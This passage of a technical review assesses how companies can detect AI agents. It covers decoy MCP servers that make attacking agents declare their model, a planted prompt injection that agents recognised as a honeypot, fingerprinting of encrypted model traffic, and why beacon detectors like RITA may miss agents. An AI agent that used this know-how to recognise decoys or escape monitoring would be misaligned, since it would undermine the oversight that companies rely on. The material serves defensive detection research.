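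### How *Say Shibboleth* identifies an attacking agent

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, get around this by making the agent supply the evidence in order to reach something it wants. In one of their decoys, an MCP server offers keys and passwords for electrical substations. Before the server releases them, the agent has to complete steps that look like normal company procedure:

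1. The server refuses to open a session until the client names the model it uses. The field for this name is the researchers' addition to a genuine MCP feature.
2. The agent requests the material for one substation.
3. The server asks for three pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change.
4. Once it accepts the last one, it releases the fake credentials.

Agents often give several model names, and many start with an old model that providers no longer offer. The researchers therefore skip any name on a list of retired and placeholder names and take the first valid one. This was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name given.

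If no valid name remains, a program matches the agent's writing to a known model. It counts sequences of two to five characters in the agent's texts, gives more weight to unusual ones, and chooses the model whose samples are most similar. Adding a new model requires collecting a few samples from it, but not retraining the program.

A separate decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model's loop and its tools. The decoy serves a log containing three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide credentials in certain formats before the model reads them, so which credential the agent uses, and whether it arrives whole or shortened, indicates the harness. The decoy also delays one response by 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether the agent's requests arrive together or one after another.

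The researchers tested 15 models, each in at least one of four harnesses, with seven kinds of attack task:

| Evidence | What it identifies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | One of 15 models | 84–90% |
| Writing style | One of 15 models | 36–54% |
| Declared name, or style if there is none | One of 15 models | 90–92% |
| Hidden credentials, time limits and order of requests | One of four harnesses | 92% |

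Guessing would give about 7% for the models and 25% for the harnesses. The combined model result stayed at 90–92% when the researchers left a harness or a kind of task out of the training data, mainly because the declared name doesn't depend on training. The harness result is less certain for Claude Code because it ran only with Claude Opus 5, which no other harness used.

Declared names are useful only if they are true. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model correctly 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. Both style figures are higher than those in the table because this test used fewer models and only one task, which the classifier had already seen.

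The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model by its writing style. This would have raised accuracy on agents that gave false names from 8% to 79%. But all the false names belonged to models outside their collection, so the test doesn't show how the rule would handle an agent that falsely claims to be one of the 15 sampled models. The rule also can't use a declared name to identify a model nobody has sampled.

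### What else could produce the response

*Say Shibboleth* reports no false-positive rate for people or scripts, because every visitor in its experiments was an AI agent. Its accuracy measures how well the method tells agents apart from each other, not how well it tells them from people or scripts. The style classifier always chooses the most similar known model, so it would assign a model to text written by a person. A person might also paste in text from a chatbot, and a script could fill the name field with a fixed value. The harness test can also mistake an ordinary program for a harness if both have the same time limit.

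Planted instructions can also cause false alarms. A security product that checks links may open a planted address without reading the text around it. A search tool may send the page to a model for a summary, so that a model reads the text but no agent is involved. Curious employees may follow the instruction themselves. A company can rule out simple link checkers by requiring an answer that depends on understanding the text, but people and summarising tools could still give that answer.

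A decoy can only detect agents that visit it. Pasquini and colleagues gave their agents attack tasks, so the agents had a reason to look for credentials, but an unapproved coding agent fixing a test has no such reason. Decoys are therefore better suited to finding intruders, and perhaps agents that stray far from their task, than to counting the agents employees use.

### How planted text loses its effect

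Planted text becomes less useful over time as developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. Pasquini and colleagues compared a published prompt injection with their own method, a requirement in the MCP handshake, on five models. The injection asked the agent to send the names of its model and harness to a special address. No agent sent its true model name in 30 runs with the injection, while the handshake requirement obtained it in 14 of 15 runs.

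The agents did send something to the address 27 times, mostly empty messages or invented names. Even a false answer could be useful to a company that only wants to know whether a visitor is an agent. But a version of the server without the injection also had the address, and the researchers don't report how often agents used it there, so it isn't clear how many of these messages the injection caused.

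The planted text also exposed the decoy. Every agent that encountered it recognised it as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs the researchers could assess, the agent then called the system a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but warned their operators. No agent treated the handshake requirement as hostile during the attack, although two of nine mentioned it when the researchers asked afterwards whether the system was a decoy.

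This advantage may not last, because the researchers have published their code and attackers can learn what the decoys look like. Pasquini and colleagues expect any deception to become less effective with use. They built an automated process in which agents attack a decoy and answer questions about what made them suspicious, and another agent then revises the design. They cite an experiment in which an attacking agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they didn't.

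### Risks of probing one's own network

A service probe should only read information. In each scan, Xu and colleagues sent each Ollama server at most one request for a list of its models and one for its version, and never asked a model to generate anything. Censys listed MCP tools but did not run them. Running an unfamiliar tool can cause damage. For example, one server that Bitsight found offered a tool for deleting running programs from a cluster of servers. Padilla also tested servers for vulnerabilities, which a company doesn't have to do if it only needs an inventory.

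Even harmless requests can overload a small server or set off the company's own alarms. Padilla allowed at most three simultaneous connections to hosting platforms that many customers share. A company can set similar limits, tell its security team when the scan will run, and give the scanner a recognisable name in the initialize request.

Planted text is riskier because the company's approved agents may read it. An agent that finds it in a shared document might follow the instruction, stop its work or report an attack that isn't happening. The instruction should therefore only tell the agent to send a harmless message to an address the company controls, and it should be placed outside the areas agents visit in normal work. The company should also remove the text afterwards, including any copies that search tools and other agents may have made.

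A company can authorise probes of its own systems, but it needs the owner's permission to probe a supplier's MCP server or an employee's private computer. A scan run from a company laptop on a home network could also reach the family's devices. To check its public addresses without probing them itself, the company can start by searching Censys or Shodan.

Some decoys also attack the visitor. Pasquini and colleagues describe Mantis, which can lead an agent to compromise its operator's machine, and BlackSea, which plants files that run code on that machine. They regard both as hacking back. The machine may be one the attacker has hijacked from someone else.

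## Classifying encrypted traffic by packet size and timing

An agent has to send requests to its model and receive the answers, even if it uses a relay that no catalogue lists, shares its TLS library with a backup script and never touches a decoy. Unless the model runs on the same machine, those packets cross the network, and anyone on the path can record their sizes, directions and times. Researchers have trained classifiers on these values to recognise the model, the agent, the task and even the subject of a conversation. Few have tested whether traffic can be identified as coming from an agent at all, which is what a company needs to know first.

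### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides what a message contains but not how long it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that modern ciphers add only a small constant *C* to each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*

Packet size and timing matter for language models because they generate an answer one token at a time, and most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. If a service sends tokens one by one, a long word produces a larger message than a short one, so the sequence of message sizes follows the word lengths. The intervals between messages show how fast the model is generating.

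The agent's loop adds a coarser pattern: an upload, a wait for the first token, the answer, and a pause until the agent uploads the tool's result. The length of the pause depends on the tool. Reading a file takes milliseconds, while running a test suite may take minutes. If the tool uses the network, its packets appear during the pause.

### Turning a trace into features

Researchers usually write a trace as a list of triples (time, size, direction), with one triple per packet. Here is an invented and much shortened trace of an agent that makes two model calls. Times are in seconds, sizes are in bytes, +1 means outgoing and −1 means incoming:

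(0.00, 1400, +1), (0.01, 1400, +1), (0.02, 900, +1), (1.20, 160, −1), (1.30, 150, −1), (1.40, 170, −1), (4.50, 1400, +1), (4.51, 1400, +1), (4.52, 1300, +1), (5.80, 155, −1), (5.90, 165, −1)

One way to condense the list is to group the packets into bursts. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in the same direction, not counting empty acknowledgements.

| Burst | Direction | Gap before it | Packets | Bytes | Probable cause |
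|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out | – | 3 | 3,700 | First request to the model |
| 2 | In | 1.18 s | 3 | 480 | Streamed answer with a tool call |
| 3 | Out | 3.10 s | 3 | 4,100 | Tool result and earlier conversation |
| 4 | In | 1.28 s | 2 | 320 | Second answer |

Another way is to cut the trace into time slices of equal length and count the packets and bytes in each direction. With slices of two seconds, the trace becomes a small table:

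| Slice | Packets out | Bytes out | Packets in | Bytes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 3 | 3,700 | 3 | 480 |
| 2–4 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 s | 3 | 4,100 | 2 | 320 |

Slices give every trace the same shape no matter how many packets it has, which is convenient for a neural network, but bursts better preserve the order of the exchange.

The last column of the first table is guesswork. An observer can't tell whether the 3.1-second gap was a tool running or a person typing a short reply. A single exchange is therefore weak evidence of an agent, while dozens of calls with pauses too short for anyone to read the answers would be much stronger evidence.

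### From reading answers to recognising models

The first attacks on streamed answers tried to recover the text. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky estimated the length of each token from packet sizes and had a language model propose sentences that fitted those lengths. They reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to Canale and Soulis. In the same year, Carlini and Nasr used timing alone to learn something about conversations, by exploiting a technique that lets services generate predictable text faster.

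*LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), by Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, uses encrypted traffic to identify the model rather than the text. Each model produces tokens at characteristic intervals that remain recognisable despite encryption, as Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. This method only requires observing traffic, whereas LLMmap has to query the model.

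McDonald and Bar Or tested whether classifiers could tell if an encrypted conversation was about one chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained the classifiers on the packet sizes and timing of the answers, then tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

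The researchers also projected the results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report 100% precision for a classifier that finds between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. This figure is less solid than it looks. For several of the same models, precision falls to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would give exactly this result:

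0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%

The 100% therefore seems to mean that a classifier raised no false alarms in a few thousand questions, which is too few to establish how many it would raise in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projection conservatively.

### AgentPrint

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies traffic fingerprinting to agents rather than models. Its method, AgentPrint, tries to recognise which of 50 GPTs someone is using. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, with their own instructions and tools, that people publish in OpenAI's store. The researchers chose from the most popular GPTs, excluding any that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT.

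A GPT for drawing diagrams produces distinctive traffic only if someone asks it for a diagram, so the researchers needed prompts that matched each GPT's functions. They first asked each GPT to describe its functions and write requests that a user might make. They then revised these requests using the GPT's public description and trial conversations, which gave them 150 prompts per GPT. To make the test harder, they gave GPTs with similar functions identical prompts and randomly varied prompt length.

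A program then typed the prompts into a browser, and the researchers recorded the traffic. They cut each trace into 1,800 slices and, as in the second table above, counted the packets and bytes in each direction for each slice, giving 7,200 numbers per trace. A convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise local patterns wherever they occur in its input, assigned each trace to a GPT.

In a closed-world test, every trace came from one of the 50 GPTs. For an open-world test, Zhang and colleagues added 428 traces from 166 other GPTs, which the network had to recognise as unknown. The table gives the macro-F1.

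| Test | Only traffic with ChatGPT | All traffic during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Open-world | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The median F1 stayed above 0.80 in the open-world tests. Including all traffic helps because some GPTs give the user links to other websites, and the program followed half of these links. A company could often recognise those sites more simply from its DNS log.

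The network was also good at recognising what a GPT was doing, such as generating an image, analysing a document or calling an outside service. The main text gives a macro-F1 of 0.924 for five kinds of behaviour, but an appendix gives 0.889 for what seems to be the same test, with no explanation for the difference.

The bigger limitation for a company looking for agents is that these GPTs run their tools on OpenAI's servers, so AgentPrint covers traffic between people's browsers and a hosted service. A coding agent on a laptop makes the model calls itself and uploads the output of its tools, and the study includes no such traffic. The prompts also make classification easier. An employee who asks the diagram GPT a casual question gets plain text, but the researchers discarded text-only answers of fewer than 500 characters.

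### The 2026 benchmark

Pouryousef and colleagues collected a larger dataset and tested three kinds of recognition on it. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 conversations. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on tasks such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts or negotiating. They calculated statistics about bursts, packet sizes, timing and order from each trace, then classified the traces with a random forest.

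The scores in the paper's abstract are higher than those in its results section. The scores for models and multi-agent tasks are balanced accuracy, the average recall over all classes.

| What the classifier identifies | Guessing | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| One of six kinds of prompt | 17% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| One of ten multi-agent tasks | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |

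In the last row, one figure is for teams whose members all talk to each other and the other is for teams coordinated by a central planner. The paper doesn't explain the differences between the columns, so it is safer to rely on the results section, which describes the tests.

The number of multi-agent runs is also unclear. The abstract gives 2,838 successful runs, but the methods section gives 4,070, of which 3,970 have valid recordings. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the dataset or an unnamed subset, but nothing in the paper explains the difference.

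Some results are useful whichever numbers are right. Burst statistics alone identified the model in 94.2% of cases, almost as often as all the features together. Timing alone identified it in 66.5% of cases, and total volume and direction in only 30.2%. A sensor that records only total bytes per connection would therefore lose most of the information.

Part of the burst signal probably comes from the server software. The smallest incoming burst had a nearly constant size for each model, and the ten models had eight such sizes among them. Pouryousef and colleagues think a fixed record, such as one that ends the stream, may explain this. If so, a provider could change the fingerprint by updating its server, without changing the model.

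In the multi-agent tests, the classifier also learned how the team was organised. When the researchers trained it on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. With traffic from only one team member, the classifier identified the task in 66.5% or 78% of cases, depending on the organisation.

Classification would be harder on a company network. Although the paper's title refers to cloud services, the researchers downloaded the ten models and ran them on their own server. All the agent teams used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and their traffic stayed on a loopback interface, which carries traffic within a single computer, so it had none of the delays and packet loss of an internet connection. Every test was also closed-world, so the classifier was never tested on traces from outside its classes.

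The researchers also assumed that the observer knows exactly where each conversation or run begins and ends. On a real laptop, an agent may have several sessions open while the user chats with the same provider in a browser. HTTP/2 can mix several exchanges in one connection, and if the observer separates them wrongly, the classifier receives a trace unlike any it was trained on. AgentPrint has the same weakness because it assumes the user talks to one GPT at a time and does nothing else online.

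### Agents that run on the monitored machine

Li and colleagues' dataset is closer to a company's situation, since its agents, including Claude Code, ran on the machines whose traffic the researchers recorded. The 13 classifiers predicted which of five kinds of work an agent was doing, without using the addresses it contacted. The best was right in 72.7% of runs, compared with about a third for always choosing the most common kind, answering general questions.

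Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network originally built to recognise websites visited through the anonymity network Tor, was one of the better classifiers at detecting malicious runs. It found 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms in 189 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.1%. In this test, 89% of its alarms were correct.

Few companies would find that a tenth of their agents' runs are malicious. If one run in 1,000 is, the base-rate formula gives

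0.85 × 0.001 / (0.85 × 0.001 + 0.011 × 0.999) ≈ 7%

An analyst would then investigate about 13 harmless runs for every malicious one. This estimate is rough because, with only two false alarms to measure from, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.1% and 4%.

### Telling agents from all other traffic

Every trace in AgentPrint and in Li and colleagues' dataset comes from an agent, and every trace in the benchmark comes from a language model. The classifiers learned to tell one agent, task or model from another, so their scores don't measure how often they would mistake a video call, file backup or software update for an agent. A classifier that must choose among 50 GPTs will label a backup as a GPT too, unless it has learned to reject unfamiliar traffic. AgentPrint's open-world test trained its classifier to reject only other GPTs.

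The closest work to the missing test is on internet routers. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) proposes that routers give priority to traffic that its sender labels as coming from an agent. Any program could use this label to get a faster connection, so the router checks whether the flow behaves like an agent's. Its classifier uses the flow's duration and speed, the ratio of sent to received data, and how evenly the packets arrive. In effect, it has to separate agents from people browsing and from bulk transfers.

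The classifier caught all 20 false claimants that behaved like bulk transfers but accepted six that copied an agent's pattern. For a company searching for agents, those six would be false alarms. When the researchers added realistic network delay, one of the timing features stopped separating agents from people, so timing results from a loopback interface may not hold on a real network.

All the flows were synthetic. Nair and Kurup generated them from the same published statistics that guided their choice of features, and they acknowledge that the results therefore don't show that real agents behave this way. The statistics come from a Cisco report that compares connections to AI models with ordinary web traffic:

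| Measure | Ordinary web | AI inference |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 643 ms | 1,292 ms |
| Median speed | 3,803 kbit/s | 338 kbit/s |
| Flows that send more than they receive | About 0.5% | About 9% |

The last row allows a rough calculation using real traffic for both AI and other flows. Suppose 1% of a company's web flows go to AI models and a sensor flags every flow that sends more than it receives. It would flag 9% of the AI flows and 0.5% of the others, so about 15% of its alarms would be right. Even those alarms would only indicate traffic to an AI model, because Cisco's figures also don't separate agents from chats. Coding agents that resend a long conversation with every call probably send more than they receive in far more than 9% of flows, but the report doesn't measure them.

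A convincing test would record traffic from ordinary company devices for several weeks, including chats, backups, build tools and video calls as well as agent runs. It would test the classifier on agent products and time periods that were not in the training data, and report false alarms per device. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 independent agent-free samples with no false alarms.

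Until such a test exists, traffic shape is more useful as a second step than as a first. Zhang and colleagues assume the observer already knows from the address that the user is talking to ChatGPT. A company can likewise identify the service first, by matching destinations against its catalogue. In the earlier example of 10,000 devices, this raises the share of agents from 2% to 9%, and the classifier only has to distinguish agents from chats. That task is still untested but looks considerably easier than distinguishing agents from everything else. However, this approach doesn't help with unlisted relays, where a company would most like to rely on traffic shape.

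Canale and Soulis point to other drawbacks of this approach. A company needs a place on the network where it can capture packets, it has to train a model for each agent and provider, and the result is only a probability.

### What padding and batching change

Providers can blur the pattern. They have done so to protect their users from eavesdroppers, but the same measures affect a company's classifier. McDonald and Bar Or tested three of them on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that remained easiest to attack:

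| Measure | How it works | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each streamed message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens in one message | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers tested real padding but simulated batching and packet injection. Batching makes text appear in larger steps, and packet injection doubles or triples the traffic. For most other models, batching reduced the score much more. Even so, the drop of a few points may matter more in practice than it seems, because an attacker looking for rare conversations can tolerate very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

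Batching doesn't fully explain which services resist the attack. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, and the best classifier scored 83.5% on its traffic. Classification scores were about 99% for Alibaba's Qwen models, even though they sent 4.4 tokens per message, and only 77.5% for Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent tokens one at a time.

Cloudflare introduced random padding in 2024 in response to work by Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. All the traces in *Whisper Leak* are older than these fixes, so a classifier trained on them might perform worse on today's traffic. A company using such a classifier would need to collect new traces and retrain it whenever a provider changes how it streams.

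Nobody has yet measured how much these countermeasures hinder the recognition of agents. Zhang and colleagues discuss them but report no results in their appendices. Padding a streamed answer does not change what the agent uploads, how many calls it makes or how long its tools take to run. The coarse pattern of the agent's loop should therefore stay more visible than the lengths of individual words. Packet injection could disrupt this pattern more if the provider also sent fake messages during the pauses.

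Ordinary variation can also make a classifier less accurate. When Pouryousef and colleagues placed extra instructions before and after each prompt, model identification accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, lowered accuracy to between 75% and 88.8%. Agents add their own long instructions to every request, so a classifier trained on bare questions may identify a model less reliably when an agent is using it.

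### What the same traffic reveals about employees

A classifier that recognises specialised agents also reveals information about their users. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an observer could infer someone's occupation from the GPTs they use. They matched each GPT's functions with the work activities listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. They then ranked 11 broad occupational groups, such as managers, medical workers and teachers, by how well they fitted the GPTs a user used most often.

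The correct group was among the first three guesses in 73.9% of cases for simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and in 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%.

The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 33 of the 49 participants were managers, technologists or clerical and service workers. Someone who knew this could always name those three groups and be right 67% of the time without looking at any GPTs. The first guess is better evidence, since it was correct for 46% of participants, whereas always guessing "manager" would be correct for 27%. Among the simulated users, the three most common groups made up only 52%, so the 73.9% is a real improvement over always naming those groups.

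The researchers also never observed these people's traffic. Participants ranked the five GPTs they would use most at work from a list of 55. The researchers then introduced errors at the rate they had measured for AgentPrint. For the simulated users, one language model generated a working day and another selected the GPTs. The study shows that a list of someone's agents can reveal their line of work, but it doesn't test the full process of inferring an occupation from network traffic.

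An employer already knows its employees' occupations, so inferring them is mainly useful to outsiders, such as the operator of a public wireless network. Other inferences could harm employees at work. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess what using each of 12,432 popular GPTs would reveal about a person. It classified 110 as pointing directly to the person's state of health, 159 to their religion and 25 to their political views. *Whisper Leak* shows that traffic from an ordinary chatbot can reveal the topic of a conversation, so these inferences may not require the person to use a specialised agent.

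Leaving the traffic encrypted therefore protects employees less than it seems to. A company that only wants to find agents can train its classifier to detect them, without classes for topics or individual GPTs. It should also delete the packet sequences soon after classification, because anyone who obtains them later can train a different classifier and run it on them.

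## How existing intrusion detection treats agent traffic

Few companies have the data to train a traffic classifier, but many already run intrusion detection tools. Some compare traffic with signatures of known attacks. Others look for beacons, which are malware's regular check-ins with the server that controls it. Like malware, agents send requests at machine speed, so both kinds of tool might flag them. These alerts could help a company find unapproved agents, but false alarms could also make real intrusions harder to notice.

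### Signature rules in Suricata

Suricata is an open-source program that puts the packets of each connection back in order and compares the contents with a set of rules. A rule describes a pattern, such as a string of characters in a web address, and tells Suricata whether to raise an alert or block the connection. For example, UTMStack, a security software vendor, has a rule for Baby Shark, attack software used mainly by North Korean groups. Baby Shark requests web addresses containing "momyshark?key=". No legitimate program does this, so the rule causes very few false alarms.

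Many companies use Emerging Threats Open (ET Open), a free collection of tens of thousands of intrusion detection rules. Without TLS inspection, Suricata can apply them only to an encrypted connection's handshake and flow statistics.

### How RITA scores beacons

A signature stops working when the malware's author changes the string it matches. Active Countermeasures, which develops RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics), gives the example of a backdoor that hides its messages in an ordinary web form field and contacts its server every 30 seconds. The malware's author can easily disguise the messages differently, but the malware still has to contact its server. RITA therefore examines how two machines communicate over a long period rather than the contents of a single connection.

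RITA reads the logs of Zeek, a network monitor that records each connection, and groups the connections by source and destination. For each pair of machines, it measures the gaps between successive connections and finds their quartiles. A quarter of the gaps are shorter than Q1, half are shorter than Q2 (the median), and three quarters are shorter than Q3. Bowley skewness measures how lopsided the gaps are:

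skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

If malware waits ten seconds between check-ins and varies this evenly by up to two seconds either way, the quartiles are 9, 10 and 11 seconds and the skewness is 0. When short gaps are common and long ones are spread out, as in web browsing, Q3 is further from the median than Q1 is, and the skewness is positive, up to a maximum of 1.

The other statistic is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how widely the gaps vary:

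MAD = median of |gap − Q2|

In the example, half of the gaps are within one second of the median, so the MAD is 1 second.

The standard deviation is more familiar than the median absolute deviation (MAD), but one unusual gap between connections can distort it. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) reports this problem with an early version of its beacon detector. If nine gaps last ten seconds and a tenth lasts ten minutes because the laptop was asleep, the standard deviation is 177 seconds, while the MAD is 0.

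RITA converts the skewness and MAD into a score between 0 and 1, with more regular gaps scoring higher. In a training exercise by Active Countermeasures, a machine contacted a server 108,858 times, about once a second. An older version of RITA calculated 0 for both statistics and gave the pair a score of 1.

Version 5 combines partial scores for timing, data size, duration and a histogram of the connections. Its settings, documented in pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), let users choose each score's weight and the minimum number of connections a pair needs, and give the category "high" a score of 0.8.

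### Sohail's experiment

Sohail tested both tools on simulated agent traffic. A Python program sent requests to a mock MCP server, which returned between 500 and 2,000 bytes each time. No language model took part. The program followed eleven timing and size profiles, of which two imitated harmless activity, two imitated malware and seven imitated agents using MCP:

| Profiles | What they imitate |
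|---|---|
| P0, P1 | A person browsing; a background job such as a health check |
| P2, P3 | Regular check-ins by Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool that intruders also use; the same at high speed |
| P4 | One agent that pauses to reason between tool calls |
| P5, P7 | A team of agents that sends requests at a steady, high rate; the same with 20% random variation |
| P6 | A burst of requests at startup, then silence |
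| P8, P9a, P10 | MCP over HTTP/2; MCP with a browser's User-Agent; MCP with large replies |

Each profile ran five times under each of three conditions: encrypted, encrypted with TLS inspection, and unencrypted. Each run lasted 60 seconds, so the 165 runs produced less than three hours of traffic.

Suricata ran with 44,236 active ET Open rules and raised no useful alert in any run. Two agent profiles averaged 0.25 alerts per run when their traffic was unencrypted, and Sohail traced these alerts to a header missing from the test program's requests. That average can't be right for five runs, because it would require 1.25 alerts, but the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

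The lack of alerts is plausible, because a request to run a database query is a normal MCP message and contains nothing like the string that identifies Baby Shark. But the two malware profiles triggered no rule either, because they copied Cobalt Strike's timing and not its content. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary MCP messages cause few false alarms with these rules. It doesn't measure how well Suricata detects an attack through MCP, although Sohail is probably right that a company would need additional rules for that.

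RITA scored every profile 0.0 under every condition. Sohail concludes that agents escape beacon detection because pauses while the model reasons make the gaps between connections too skewed and variable.

### Why the scores of zero are inconclusive

The simulated malware also scored 0.0, even though RITA is meant to find regular check-ins. Sohail explains that each run of the malware profiles produced fewer than 12 connection records. When a pair has too few connections for stable quartiles, RITA reports 0.0 instead of marking the score as unknown.

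This is surprising for P3, which sent about ten requests a second. Sohail had expected some 600 gaps per run and chose the length of the runs partly to get that many. The test program probably sent many requests over the same connection, as most HTTP clients do. Zeek's connection log has one record per connection, however many requests it carries, so nearly all the gaps the experiment was designed to measure would be missing from RITA's data.

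The agent profiles probably had the same problem. P4's gaps average about 5.1 seconds, so it could make only about 12 tool calls in a minute. Even if every call opened a new connection, P4 would have had about as many connections as the malware profiles that RITA couldn't score. Sohail attributes the agent profiles' zero scores to a genuine blind spot but doesn't report how many connections the profiles made.

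Skewness and spread also don't explain the score for P5, whose requests are regular by design. Both statistics should be close to 0 for P5, which should give it a high score, but it scored 0.0 like all the others. Too few connections would also explain this result.

For P4 the two statistics are easy to calculate. Its gaps follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap has a normal distribution, here with mean μ = 1.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below the mean and another quarter lies as far above it, so the quartiles in seconds are:

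- Q1 = e^(1.5 − 0.674 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2
- Q2 = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5
- Q3 = e^(1.5 + 0.674 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3

The skewness is about 0.17, and the MAD is about 1.5 seconds. The table compares P4 with the beacon from the earlier example and with P1, the simulated background job. P1's gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten seconds. The last column averages 1 − skewness and 1 − MAD/median. This is a rough illustration, not RITA's formula.

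| Gaps | Median | Skewness | MAD | MAD/median | Rough regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon, 10 s ± 2 s | 10.0 s | 0 | 1.0 s | 10% | 0.95 |
| P4, reasoning agent | 4.5 s | 0.17 | 1.5 s | 33% | 0.75 |
| P1, background job | 6.9 s | 0.26 | 4.8 s | 69% | 0.52 |

P4 is less regular than the beacon, but its skewness is far from extreme and is lower than that of the human browsing profile, which follows an exponential distribution (Weibull with k = 1). RITA could well score P4 below 0.8, in which case an analyst might never look at it. Missing data would explain a score of exactly 0.0 much better than these values do.

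The experiment therefore can't show whether agents evade a working beacon detector, or whether random variation in P7 or a browser's User-Agent in P9a would affect detection.

The paper's alarm threshold is also uncertain, because it is 0.8 in the text and 0.85 in a figure. Sohail attributes both values to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA lists RITA among useful tools but explicitly doesn't vouch for its effectiveness. However, 0.8 matches RITA's own "high" category.

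### What a sound test would need

Before drawing any conclusion about agents, researchers should check that RITA detects a known beacon in their test network. Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* describes one they could use. Its delay was set to 30 seconds with 25% random variation, the recorded gaps were between 22 and 30 seconds, and RITA rated it "critical". If RITA scored a beacon like this 0.0, something would be wrong with the setup.

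The recordings also have to be much longer. According to Active Countermeasures' *Intro to RITA v5!*, RITA analyses the previous 24 hours of data every hour. *Automated Threat Hunting for Network Beacons Using Zeek and Math* describes an exercise with 24 hours of logs from a network with AsyncRAT, malware that checks in every 6.5 seconds with a variation of 1.5 seconds. At that rate, it would make about 13,000 connections a day. Some of RITA's settings also require activity in a minimum number of different hours, which no one-minute recording can provide.

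The test should use real agents doing real work, including their calls to the model. A coding agent may make calls every few seconds during a task and then do nothing until the developer returns. It may also keep one connection open for an hour, leaving RITA with no gaps between connections to measure. RITA scores long connections separately, so the agent might still appear in its results because of the connection's length. The researchers should report the number of connections with every score so readers can tell a low score from a missing one.

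During continuous monitoring, RITA can raise the score of a destination that the company's machines have only just begun to contact, or that only one or two of them contact. Active Countermeasures explains that RITA turns these features off for imported packet recordings, because a short recording doesn't show what is normal on the network. RITA can also raise the score for a rare User-Agent, though Active Countermeasures says this may come from a specialised but harmless application. A home-made agent that contacts an unknown relay could meet all three conditions, so RITA might draw attention to it even if its timing is irregular. None of these increases would apply to a popular agent that half the company uses.

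The test network should also include ordinary automation, such as update checks and monitoring scripts, so that the researchers can measure false alarms at several thresholds. Without it, a high score for agents would show that RITA flags them, but not that it can distinguish them from other automated traffic.

A result for RITA may not apply to other beacon detectors. Elastic, which makes log search software, found that measuring every gap was too slow for large datasets. Its detector instead divides time into slices and compares the number of events and the average bytes in each. An agent's reuse of connections and its bursts of activity would affect these numbers differently than they affect the gaps.

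The detector in *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* does use gaps, but it groups similar ones into a histogram and compares this with the histogram of a perfectly regular beacon. The distance between the two is the Jeffrey divergence:

d(H, K) = Σ (hᵢ log(hᵢ/mᵢ) + kᵢ log(kᵢ/mᵢ))

Here hᵢ and kᵢ are the shares of gaps in bar i of the two histograms, and mᵢ is their average. The distance is 0 when the histograms are identical, and the detector labels a connection as automated when the distance is below a threshold. Wider bars make the detector more tolerant of variation. Whether it labels P4 as automated would depend on the bar width and the threshold, so researchers would have to test this separately.

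### Agents that trigger rules written for attackers

Evidence from endpoints shows the opposite problem, where security software mistakes an agent for an intruder. In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security vendor Sophos counted its customers' Windows machines on which a process started by an AI agent triggered one of its behavioural rules during seven days in June 2026. Some of these rules block the action, while others silently record it.

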